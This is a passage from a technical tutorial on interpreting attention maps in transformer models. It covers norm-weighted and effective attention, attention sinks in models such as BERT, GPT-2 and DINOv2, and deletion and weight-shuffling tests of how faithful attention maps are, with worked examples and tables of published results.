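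## Why a token can receive high attention and contribute little

A token whose value vector is close to zero adds almost nothing to a head's output, even if it receives 90 percent of the attention and appears dark on the attention map. It can still affect the decision, because the attention it receives is no longer available to other tokens.

### Weighting attention by the length of the vector

The first correction to an attention map is to multiply each weight by the length of the vector it applies to. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed this score, which one can call norm-weighted attention:

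$$\|a_{t,i}\, v_i W_O\| = a_{t,i}\,\|v_i W_O\|$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, here the value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix $W_O$. An attention weight of 0.90 on a vector of length 0.1 gives 0.09, while a weight of 0.08 on a vector of length 5 gives 0.40, so multiplying by length can reverse the ranking of two tokens.

Kobayashi and colleagues tried it on BERT, a Google language model that reads a whole passage at once, using 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT's input has a separator token after each paragraph. Earlier research had found that separators receive very large weights, but that changing those weights did not affect BERT's predictions. This is because the vectors at the separators are short, and they tend to be shortest where the weight is highest. The rank correlation between weight and length was -0.69 for separators, -0.25 for commas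 and full stops, and -0.06 for ordinary tokens. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, though they did not get lower weights. An attention map of BERT therefore exaggerates the contribution of separators most, followed by that of punctuation and common words.

The correction needs no extra runs of the model. But a length has no sign, and a long vector may have no bearing on the choice between two answers. A dot product solves both problems. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the vectors with which the model computes the logits of answers $A$ and $B$, then

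$$c_i = (v_i W_O)\cdot(u_A - u_B)$$

is what a full unit of attention to position $i$ would add to the decision score, and the head adds $\sum_i a_{t,i}\,c_i$ in total. This covers only the head's direct effect on the logits. It ignores the rescaling that most models apply just before computing them, and whatever later layers do with the head's output.

### Three tokens, worked by hand

Suppose that a single head settles the decision. It gives three tokens weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and their contents $c_i$ are 0, 5 and -1. The decision score is

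$$D = 0.90 \times 0 + 0.08 \times 5 + 0.02 \times (-1) = 0.38$$

One can remove a token from this sum by setting its content to zero and keeping all the weights, or by blocking attention to it. If attention is blocked, the softmax redistributes the token's weight among the remaining tokens, because the weights must still sum to 1. Without the first token, the other two weights grow from 0.08 and 0.02 to 0.8 and 0.2, and the score becomes $0.8 \times 5 - 0.2 = 3.8$.

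| Token | Weight | Content | Score with content set to zero | Score with attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0 | 0.38 | 3.80 |
| Second | 0.08 | 5 | -0.02 | -0.02 |
| Third | 0.02 | -1 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The first token passes on no content, yet blocking attention to it moves the decision score by 3.42, far more than anything else does. This doesn't change the model's answer. Without the second token, the score falls below zero, to about -0.02, and the model switches to the other answer. An attention map ranks the first token highest, but norm-weighted attention gives it zero.

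A little algebra gives the effect of blocking any token $k$:

$$D - D_{-k} = \frac{a_k}{1-a_k}\,(c_k - D)$$

The effect of removing a token depends on how far its content lies from the score the head already produces. This difference is multiplied by a factor of 9 for an attention weight of 0.90 and about 0.09 for a weight of 0.08. Removing a token with zero content leaves the score unchanged only if the score is already zero, so removing a heavily attended token with no content can change the score a great deal.

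The two columns of scores differ because setting the token's content to zero tests only what the token carries, while blocking attention to it also tests routing, which is the token's effect on how much weight the others get. Deleting the token from the text changes both content and routing, so a deletion test alone can't separate them. Replacing the first token with another word might have no effect if the new word also attracts 90 percent of the attention and has an empty value vector. In a real model, other heads and later layers also react to the change, so the size of the routing effect has to be measured experimentally.

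### Different weights with the same output

The head would produce the same score of 0.38 with weights of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.52, since $0.18 \times 5 - 0.52 = 0.38$. An attention map would then rank the third token highest.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that such alternatives always exist for long enough texts. A real head outputs a whole vector, so an alternative has to match every entry. Let $n$ be the number of tokens and $d_v$ the length of the value vectors. A change $\delta_i$ in the weights leaves the output as it was if

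$$\sum_i \delta_i v_i = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i \delta_i = 0$$

For a text of $n$ tokens and value vectors of length $d_v$, a change to the attention weights that leaves the head's output the same must satisfy $d_v + 1$ equations in $n$ unknowns. There are at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent changes of this kind when this number is positive. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough change keeps them valid. BERT's heads have value vectors of length 64, which leaves at least 63 independent changes for a text of 128 tokens. The weights are therefore not identifiable in the statistical sense, which means that nobody could work them out from the head's output.

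Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that cancels out, and call the remainder effective attention. In the three-token example, the effective attention weights are 0, 0.073 and -0.015. When they applied this method to BERT, the peak at the separator tokens in the middle layers disappeared, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found from the vector lengths. Effective attention can be negative and does not sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a variant that remains a probability distribution.

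*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects to the proof because it ignores that a model computes its weights from queries and keys through a softmax. When that step is included, identifiability depends heavily on the length of the keys. And the model does compute one particular set of weights for any given text.

The original and alternative weights give the same output but respond differently when a token is removed. Blocking attention to the first token raises the score to 3.8 with the original weights, but only to 0.54 with the alternative weights. Effective attention therefore discards information about routing along with the part that cancels out. It is a reasonable correction for a reader who wants to know what the head passed on, but a poor guide to what would happen without a token.

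### Positions that hold other tokens' content

A position can also have a long value vector that mostly carries information from other tokens. Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT on 408 sentences with an average of 58 tokens. For each position and layer, they computed the gradient of the position's vector with respect to every input token, then calculated each token's share of the total gradient length. The position's own token had a median share of 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the twelfth and last.

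A share of 10.7 percent is still several times an equal share among 58 tokens. In the last two layers, the position's own token was the largest contributor about 70 percent of the time. A simple linear map could also recover 93 percent of the original tokens from the last layer's vectors. So a vector late in the model usually still shows which word it started from, even though it depends mostly on other words. These shares are calculated from gradients and have the same weaknesses, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the steady decline.

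Norm-weighted attention doesn't correct this error, because it measures how much a position contributes, and by layer 10 a position holds information from other tokens as well as its own. The first position in a left-to-right model is an exception because it can attend only to itself.

### Attention sinks

The first position is also the most common place for an attention sink in such models. The weights in a head must sum to 1 even when the text contains nothing relevant to the head's function, as when a head that copies names processes a text without names. If the head can put that weight on a position with a near-zero value vector, it adds almost nothing to the running sum. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists studies that found such small value vectors at sinks in the language models BERT, Llama and OLMo, and in vision transformers, which process images as sequences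 of patches.

Some tests on language models support this account. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) set the first token's value vector to zero in heads that gave the token more than 75 percent of their attention, and concluded that the vector carried no useful content there. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed single heads from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a head that attended strongly to the first token barely changed the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The second test removes the head's whole output, so it provides little evidence about what the head would do if it had to attend to something else.

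### How GPT-2 produces its sink

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced an attention sink to particular parameters. They tested the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn equally from film reviews, mathematics problems and code. They measured the sink as the average attention from tokens in the second half of a text to the first position, across all heads in layers 4 to 11. This average was 0.563 in the unmodified model.

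GPT-2 adds a fixed learned vector, the query bias, to every query, so a key's dot product with this bias changes its position's attention score by the same amount for every attending token. GPT-2 also adds a learned position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. The first layer's feedforward network turns the first position's vector into a signal with three very large entries, and the key matrices map this signal to keys that align with the query bias. The first position then gets a high score from every later token, regardless of the text.

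The paper counts ten interventions, one of which is the unmodified model.

| Change | Attention to first position | Percent of original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100.0 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 | 44.7 |
| Give the first position the second one's position vector | 0.017 | 3.0 |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6.2 |
| Make the same swap with the raw position vectors | 0.557 | 99.0 |
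| Set the first token's own vector to zero | 0.561 | 99.7 |
| Skip all feedforward networks | 0.283 | 50.3 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5 |
| Zero the key weights for the three enormous entries | 0.367 | 65.2 |
| Zero the key weights for three random entries | 0.563 | 100.0 |

The row in which the first token's own vector is zero is the most useful for reading an attention map, because the sink kept 99.7 percent of its strength without any word in that position. If an attention map of GPT-2 highlights the word "Please" at the start of a prompt, it would very probably have highlighted any other first word too.

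Ran-Milo and colleagues measured attention, not the model's predictions, so their results don't show how the sink affects the output. The circuit is also specific to this kind of model. Sinks occur in models without query biases, in models without feedforward networks and in models without position vectors, so those models must produce them in other ways.

### Emptying a sink or blocking it

In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) ran the two interventions from the three-token example on small trained models and vision transformers, but not on any language models.

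In one toy task, a single attention head had to leave some positions of a 32-token sequence unchanged and overwrite the rest. The head put 99.3 percent of its attention on a dedicated token at positions that needed no change, and 1.2 percent at the others. After the output matrix, the dedicated token's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.87 for ordinary tokens. Setting that vector to zero left the model's error at 0.019, while replacing it with an ordinary value vector raised the error to 0.500. Blocking attention to the token raised the error to 0.144, so the head needed to be able to attend to the token even though its value vector added almost nothing to the output.

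A second task required a two-layer model to select one token and add a transformed copy of it to every position. Attention again concentrated on a single token, with the selected token receiving 97 percent of the second layer's attention. This time, setting that token's value vector to zero raised the error from 0.048 to 3.07. Replacing it with the selected token's value vector from another sequence made the model add that sequence's content to every position. Fesser and colleagues call this broadcasting, and it can't be distinguished on an attention map from a sink that contributes little.

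They found both kinds in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers from Meta. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Setting those vectors to zero changed the model's final vectors little, while blocking attention to the sinks changed them considerably more. Many sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length, and zeroing those did affect the final vectors. Replacing them with the sink's value vectors from a different image had a much smaller effect, so most of what these sinks broadcast seems to be the same for every image. A long value vector therefore doesn't show that its content came from the particular input.

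Evidence from blocking sinks in language models supports the same conclusion but is more limited. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports from earlier research that removing sinks can severely damage models that write from left to right. Language models that fill in masked words over several rounds lose little performance when sinks are removed. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studied two language models that also take in sound and video. Zeroing the largest entry of the sink's key moved attention from the sink to other tokens, and the models did worse on two benchmarks. This is consistent with the sink keeping heads from mixing in content they don't need. However, pushing each head's output towards the sink's value vector improved performance, so that small vector may carry information in these models.

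### Sinks in an image generator

In image generation, whether the most-attended positions matter depends on what is measured. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, studied Stable Diffusion 3, which turns a prompt into an image by removing noise over many steps. For 553 prompts, they blocked attention to the most-attended position for each head in layer 12 at every step. They compared each image with the one the unmodified model made from the same random starting noise.

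Blocking the most-attended positions, which had received 9.5 percent of the attention on average, had no detectable effect on either of two scores. An automatic score for how well the image matches the prompt changed by -0.0005, with a 95 percent interval from -0.0017 to 0.0007. A score that predicts human preferences changed by 0.0003, which is also within chance.

The images themselves did change, however. In a smaller comparison with 64 prompts, Wu and Summa blocked the same position in all heads of the layer and measured the visual difference from the original image. The difference was 0.347 for the most-attended position and 0.053 for a random one. The new image still matched the prompt but looked noticeably different. Blocking 10 or more of the most-attended positions also lowered the predicted preference score more than random blocking did. No people rated the images, so "almost unchanged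 quality" refers only to automatic scores.

This result shouldn't be carried over to models that generate text from left to right. Stable Diffusion 3 attends in all directions and revises the whole image at each step, while those models can't revise a token once they have generated it. The most-attended positions in Stable Diffusion 3 were also almost never the first one.

### Recognising these cases in a map

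A sink shows up as a dark column because nearly every row gives the same position a high weight. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, use a simple rule to find sinks in language models. They skip the first 16 tokens and average the attention that each head's later tokens give to the first position. If the average exceeds 0.3 in at least half of a layer's heads, the layer has a sink. The rule is best applied to the prompt being studied, because the layer where a sink first forms can vary between prompts. In Qwen3, it was layer 3 for 10 prompts and layer 7 for 40 others. One can average the columns for separators and punctuation in the same way. Putting a different word first and redrawing the map shows whether the dark column depends on the word or the position.

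Norm-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector. If a dark column in the attention map fades after this weighting, the token's value vector is short, so the token contributes little despite receiving high attention. If the column stays dark, the token may be adding the same content at every position. This can be tested by comparing the head's output at several positions, and then on an unrelated text. If the output is nearly the same vector everywhere in both texts, the content doesn't depend on this prompt.

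When a head has value vectors of length 64, alternative attention weights that produce the same output are guaranteed to exist for any input of 66 or more tokens. In the first layer, the vector at each position comes only from that token and its place in the text, so the token label on the map is accurate. In later layers, vectors also carry information from other tokens. If a full stop has a high norm-weighted score there, its vector probably contains content from the sentence before it.

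Hiding the sink's column and rescaling the rest makes the other tokens visible but overstates their contributions. In the three-token example, this would display weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which would give a score of 3.8. The model's head actually had weights of 0.08 and 0.02 and a score of 0.38.

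## Removing or replacing the highlighted tokens

If a map has found the tokens that drive a decision, removing them should change the decision score more than removing other tokens would. The model should also produce about the same score from the highlighted tokens alone. Anyone who can run the model on altered text and read its output probabilities can check both, even without access to its weights.

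### The deletion test

The experimenter ranks the tokens by their scores on the map, removes the top token or replaces it in a way fixed beforehand, and records the decision score. The same is then done for the top two tokens, the top three, and so on. A second series keeps only the top $k$ tokens and removes the rest. Both series are worth repeating with random rankings, to measure how far the score moves when the text loses any $k$ tokens. They are also worth repeating with a ranking by leave-one-out score, which roughly indicates what a good map could achieve. Leave-one-out scores miss redundant tokens, so a better ranking may exist.

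Let $T_k$ be the set of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens. Two differences summarise the runs:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}_k = D(x) - D(x \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency}_k = D(x) - D(T_k)$$

Here $D(x \setminus T_k)$ is the decision score without the top $k$ tokens, and $D(T_k)$ is the score with only those tokens. High comprehensiveness is good, and so is low sufficiency, despite its name, because a value of zero means that the top tokens alone reproduce the score. DeYoung and colleagues introduced both measures in 2020 with ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, using the probability of the predicted answer in place of $D$. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* averages each measure over the top 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens.

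The deletion curve plots $D_k = D(x \setminus T_k)$ against the fraction of tokens removed. For a text of $n$ tokens, the area under it is

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{D_{k-1} + D_k}{2}$$

If a map is good, the score falls early as its highlighted tokens are removed or replaced, so the area under the score curve is small. Some researchers instead plot the share of decisions that have flipped, in which case a larger area is better.

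### Five words, worked by hand

Suppose a model classifies the hotel review "Lovely view but filthy room". Its decision score is the logit of "negative" minus the logit of "positive". Each word is one token and adds a fixed amount to the score, which is 0 for an empty text.

| Word | Contribution to the score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lovely | -2 | 0.40 |
| view | -0.5 | 0.10 |
| but | 1 | 0.05 |
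| filthy | 4 | 0.30 |
| room | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The contributions add up to 3, so the model calls the review negative. They are also the leave-one-out scores, because no word's effect depends on the others. Removing the words from the top of each ranking gives these decision scores:

| Words removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered by attention | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 |
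| Ordered by leave-one-out score | 3 | -1 | -2 | -2.5 | -2 | 0 | -1.2 |
| Average over random orders | 3 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.5 |

Measured by area, the attention map is worse than random, but with $k = 2$ it looks better. Removing "Lovely" and "filthy" lowers the score from 3 to 1, so comprehensiveness is 2, compared with 1.2 for random pairs. Keeping only those two words gives a score of 2, so sufficiency is 1, compared with 1.8 for random pairs. The leave-one-out ranking has a comprehensiveness of 5 and a sufficiency of -2. With $k = 1$ the attention map does badly, because removing "Lovely" raises the score to 5. Reporting only the result for $k = 2$ would therefore make the map look good.

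Removing tokens in the order of the leave-one-out ranking flips the decision after one removal, while following the attention ranking produces only a tie, and only once all the text is gone.

### How often the most-attended item decides

Serrano and Smith counted flips of this kind in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). They trained classifiers to sort Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and to predict the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. In their main model, a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, produces a vector for each sentence. A final attention layer combines these vectors into one vector for the document. To erase a sentence, they set its attention weight to zero and rescaled the other weights to sum to 1.

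This leaves the words in the text, so other sentence vectors may still carry information from the erased sentence. It tests attention only as a guide to the vectors that enter the last layer. Serrano and Smith describe this as the lowest standard one might expect attention to meet. The table gives the percentage of documents whose label changed.

| Dataset | Sentences per document | Most-attended sentence erased | Random other sentence erased |
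|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| IMDB | 16.2 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 10.3 | 5.4 |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 10.4 | 3.4 |

Erasing the most-attended sentence flipped the label two to five times as often as erasing a random one, so attention did carry some information. But in more than 85 percent of documents, erasing it did not change the label. Serrano and Smith think redundancy explains part of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences. Erasing the most-attended sentence nearly always changed the predicted probabilities more than erasing the random one did, but often only slightly more, even when its attention weight was higher by 0.4.

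They then erased items from the top of a ranking until the label changed. They ranked items by attention weight, at random, by the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each attention weight, and by that gradient multiplied by the weight. The comparison doesn't require the gradient ranking to be correct, because if any other ranking changes the label with fewer erasures, the attention ranking has missed a smaller set of decisive items.

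Sixteen of the models had an encoder, which mixes information between words or sentences before the attention layer. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than attention to change the label on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the reverse. In ten of them, this was true for more than half of all documents. Even so, every ranking usually required erasing a large share of the items. In several cases, the median document kept its label until all or nearly all the items were erased, even though Serrano and Smith had excluded documents whose label never changed.

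In 14 of the 24 models, attention was better than the gradient at finding a single item whose erasure flips the label, but the gradient multiplied by the attention weight did better than attention in all 24. In models without an encoder, far fewer erasures were enough to flip the label, and attention did about as well as the gradient or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few words over many vectors.

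Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, found evidence for this explanation. They repeated the erasure test on an LSTM, a common recurrent network, and again had to erase many vectors before the label flipped. When they made the network's vectors differ more from one another, the label flipped much sooner. On question answering, even the unmodified network's answer changed quickly, because erasing the vectors of the answer words removed the answer.

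These results come from classifiers with one attention layer before the output, not from transformers with many heads and layers. Serrano and Smith also warn that flips are too coarse a measure for language models, whose vocabularies are so large that almost any change might alter the output. A decision score between two named answers avoids that problem.

### A sensible map that missed the influential word

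People may approve of a map that does badly on such a test. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained an LSTM to classify the sentiment that one party in a sentence holds towards another. They also trained the model's attention to concentrate on the words that annotators had marked as expressing the sentiment. In about 700 judgements on a dataset called MPQA, crowd workers found the trained attention sensible 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 87.9 percent for ordinary attention.

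Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn and identified the most influential word as the one that lowered the model's confidence most when masked. Someone going down the trained attention ranking would have had to check 17 words on average to find it. The words ranked above it held 0.688 of the total attention, compared with the 0.5 that Zhong and colleagues expected from chance. By that measure, the attention map did worse than chance, even though people found it sensible.

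The standard is probably too strict. Suppose a map gives four words weights of 0.80, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, and the influential word is equally likely to be any of them. The total weight on the words ranked above it is then 0, 0.80, 0.90 or 0.96, which averages 0.665. An uninformative map can therefore score well above 0.5 if its attention is concentrated. The result is good evidence that the attention didn't help to find the influential word, but weaker evidence that the attention pointed away from that word.

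On their second dataset, the same training made attention much more faithful. For correctly classified sentences, the share of attention ranked above the influential word fell from 0.78 to 0.10, and training with 100 annotated examples was enough to lower it to 0.12. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the annotations explain the difference between the datasets. Annotators marked phrases averaging more than four words in MPQA and fewer than two in the second dataset, so the model learned to attend to unnecessary words in MPQA.

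### Checking the sign of the top token

In the hotel review, the attention map ranks "Lovely" first, but that word is evidence against the decision. The faithfulness violation test looks for this error. For each input, it takes the token $x^*$ whose score $w(x^*)$ is largest in absolute value, and measures how much the model's confidence falls when that token is missing:

$$\Delta C = f(x) - f(x \setminus x^*)$$

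Here $f$ is the probability of the original prediction. The map violates faithfulness if $w(x^*)\,\Delta C < 0$, which means that removing a token with a positive score raises the confidence, or removing one with a negative score lowers it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* reports the percentage of cases in which this happened, averaged over its models and datasets. The two transformers in the table answer questions about images, so some of their tokens are image regions.

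| Method | Simpler attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Raw attention | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Gradient times input | 12.1 | 50.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5 | 41.9 |
| Attention times its gradient, last layer | 6.9 | 28.7 |
| Attention times its gradient, all layers | not applicable | 21.2 |

On the transformers, raw attention was barely better than random scores. Attention weights are never negative, so the test counts a violation whenever the token with the highest weight opposes the prediction. This isn't a problem for someone who uses the map only to find tokens that mattered in either direction. But most people who see a darkly highlighted word assume it supports the answer.

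Multiplying attention by its gradient reduced violations the most. On Yelp reviews, they fell from 31 percent to 2 percent with the full gradient, to 16 percent with only its sign, and to 15 percent with only its absolute size. The size can't correct a sign, so it must have helped by changing which token ranked highest.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency don't replace the violation test. Sufficiency scores were much the same for inputs with and without a violation, because both measures cover a large share of the tokens and a wrong sign on the top-ranked token has little effect on the average. The violation test checks only the top-ranked token and doesn't measure the size of its effect.

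### Missing evidence or damaged text

A large change in the decision score can mean that the model has lost evidence it relied on, or that the damaged text has disrupted the computation. Few models are trained on text with words missing in arbitrary places, so the score may depend on the gaps as much as on the missing words. Hase and colleagues' objection to placeholders therefore applies to every point on a deletion curve. The problem is greatest when measuring sufficiency, because keeping 5 percent of a 200-word review leaves ten scattered words.

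Comparing the map with random removal only partly solves this problem. Removing a verb may disrupt a sentence more than removing an adjective, so a map that mostly highlights verbs could do better than random removal even if the model's decision depended on the adjectives.

**Retraining after removal.** In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The experimenter computes a map for every training and test example and removes the same share of top-scoring features from each. The experimenter then trains a new model on the altered training set and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal and retraining, the maps identified useful information. Unfamiliar gaps in the input can't explain the drop, because the new model was trained on examples with the same kind of gaps.

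But the new model may use different evidence than the original did. Suppose every negative review contains both "filthy" and "stained", and the original model uses only "filthy". A correct map highlights "filthy", but when that word is removed, the new model learns to use "stained" instead. Its accuracy stays the same, so the correct map looks useless. The gaps can also reveal the label if the maps place them differently in positive and negative reviews. ROAR is better suited to finding which tokens in a dataset carry information about the label than to finding which ones drove a particular model's decision. It also requires a new training run for each method at each level of removal, which is impractical for a large language model.

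Replacing a token with a plausible alternative keeps the text natural, but the new word may give the model the same evidence. In the hotel review, the score without "filthy" is -1. If "dirty" contributes 3.5, substituting it gives 2.5 and the decision stands. "Cramped", which contributes 2, gives 1, while "spotless", which contributes -3, gives -4. A language model would mostly suggest complaints, so averaging over its suggestions would understate the importance of "filthy", as it does for any predictable token. When the developer can name the fact being tested, a substitute chosen to change that fact is more informative than the word that fits best.

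**Training with masks.** Hase and colleagues instead trained the model itself on inputs with missing tokens, as Steerling-8B's developers later did. Unlike ROAR, this tests the model being explained, and one training run is enough for every map. However, it prepares the model only for the kinds and amounts of masking used in training. Training a finished model further would change it slightly, and a map of the new model might not be faithful to the original.

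### Keeping the amount of text equal

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) corrects a different fault in tests that use a map's scores as probabilities. In the tests it revises, which date from 2024, a token with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of keeping its vector and a 10% chance of having it set to zero. A retention measure records how well the output survives this masking. A removal measure swaps the probabilities, so that high-scoring tokens usually disappear, and records how far the output moves. Both measures, on which higher values are better, compare the model's full next-token distribution before and after masking, then divide the result by the effect of setting every token's vector to zero.

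The fault is that a method with higher scores keeps more of the text. On IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores kept 80 words on average, and integrated gradients kept 18. Huang and Chan therefore raise each map's scores $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the tokens:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Scores of 0.64 and 0.16, for instance, average 0.40. To keep 60 percent of the tokens, one sets $\alpha$ to 0.5, which turns the scores into 0.8 and 0.4 without changing their ranking. The researchers repeated this for 19 values of $\pi$ between 0.05 and 0.95, with 15 random maskings for each, and took the area under the resulting curve. They tested nine sets of scores, including random ones, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The tasks were two kinds of sentiment classification, yes-or-no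 questions about a passage (BoolQ), questions about stories, and writing biographies.

The correction changes the ranking of the methods considerably. The table shows the retention measure for IMDb reviews with Llama, with ranks in brackets. The two columns of scores use different scales, so only the ranks can be compared.

| Method | Words kept before correction | Original score | Corrected score |
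|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 (1) | 0.590 (3) |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 (2) | 0.551 (8) |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 (3) | 0.585 (4) |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 (4) | 0.574 (5) |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 (4) | 0.568 (7) |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 (6) | 0.570 (6) |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 (7) | 0.603 (1) |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 (8) | 0.592 (2) |

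Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines attention with gradients. DeepLIFT propagates differences from a reference input back through the layers, and Value Zeroing measures the effect of zeroing a token's internal representation. Random scores fell from second place to last, where they should be. Attention and Value Zeroing rose from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

Across all five tasks, no method was clearly best on retention. Grad-ELLM had the best average on removal, with 0.919 against 0.887 for the runner-up on Llama and 0.520 against 0.517 on Mistral. This is weak evidence for the method, because Huang and Chan used the same measures to choose its number of layers for each dataset and model. They also found that most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above one half.

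The correction equalises the amount of text but doesn't make it more natural, because masking still sets vectors to zero. Huang and Chan acknowledge this, and their BoolQ results suggest it matters. With Llama, random scores got 1.888 on the removal measure, where 1 is the effect of blanking the whole input, so partly blanked text changed the output far more than entirely blank text did. Lost evidence alone can hardly explain this, because random scores don't single out the evidence for either answer.

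They also repeated the test with the attention weights fixed at their original values, so that masking a token removed its content but did not redirect attention. Several methods then consistently beat raw attention. This fits the three-token example, in which the most-attended token passed on no content.

### Signs that a deletion test has misled

The verdict on a map can change with the replacement or the measure, so this is the first thing to check. Huang and Chan found such a reversal on SST2, a set of single sentences from film reviews. When they removed tokens outright in steps of 5 percent and recorded flipped decisions, last-layer attention beat random scores on both models, by 0.331 to 0.287 on Llama and by 0.355 to 0.290 on Mistral. When they used the corrected removal measure, attention lost to random scores on both. The replacement and the measure both changed, so it is unclear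 which caused the reversal.

Removing random tokens may also do as much harm as removing the highlighted ones. On the same sentences, random scores beat seven of the eight attribution methods on one model and all eight on the other. Removing several words may damage a short sentence whichever words they are. Keeping $k$ small helps, as does using many random rankings and reporting the spread of their results, since a single random ranking may be unusually good or bad. Checking the two answers' probabilities separately can also reveal that the text is too damaged to show which tokens mattered.

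Redundant tokens can make a good map score badly on comprehensiveness. If a prompt states the decisive fact twice and the map highlights only one statement, removing that statement doesn't change the decision, so comprehensiveness is zero. Keeping only that statement preserves the decision, so sufficiency is also zero, which is a good score on that measure. A token or sentence that is enough by itself but makes no difference when removed very likely has a duplicate elsewhere in the text. Removing it together with each of the other candidates in turn will find the duplicate.

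## Changing the attention weights while keeping the tokens

Deleting a token changes both the model's input and its attention weights. An experimenter can test the attention map separately by keeping the text fixed and changing only the weights. They can shuffle the weights among the tokens, replace them with a different set, or set the weights on chosen tokens to zero. If the output stays the same, the original weights made no difference at that point in the model. The tokens may still have mattered, because their content can reach the output by another route.

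Researchers usually report two distances. The total variation distance compares the output probabilities $p$ and $q$ before and after the change:

$$\text{TVD}(p,q) = \frac12 \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

For a classifier with two labels, this is the change in the probability of either label, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.70 gives 0.20. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two sets of attention weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, through their average $m_i = (\alpha_i + \beta_i)/2$:

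$$\text{JSD}(\alpha,\beta) = \frac12 \sum_i \alpha_i \ln\frac{\alpha_i}{m_i} + \frac12 \sum_i \beta_i \ln\frac{\beta_i}{m_i}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when no token has weight in both sets. For example, it is 0.31 between weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the divergence between the weights is high and the distance between the outputs is low, two very different attention maps lead to nearly the same prediction.

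### Jain and Wallace's experiments

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, ran such tests on recurrent models with one attention layer. A bidirectional LSTM produced a vector for each word, and the attention layer combined these vectors into one, from which the model computed its answer. The tasks included judging reviews, sorting news, finding diagnoses in hospital notes, answering questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

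They first compared the attention weights with gradients, using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The mean correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. At 0.08, the rankings agree on 54 percent of pairs, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, and at 0.47 they agree on about 74 percent. Correlations between attention weights and leave-one-out scores were similar, from 0.05 to 0.44.

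With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately and then averages the results, the correlation with gradients was much higher, ranging from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network causes the difference, because it mixes information from the whole text into every word's vector, while the map still labels each vector with a single word.

Next, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The median change was often small, even when one word had received a large share of the attention. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 in total variation distance for classification, or 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the original weights and the new ones came close to its maximum of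 0.69.

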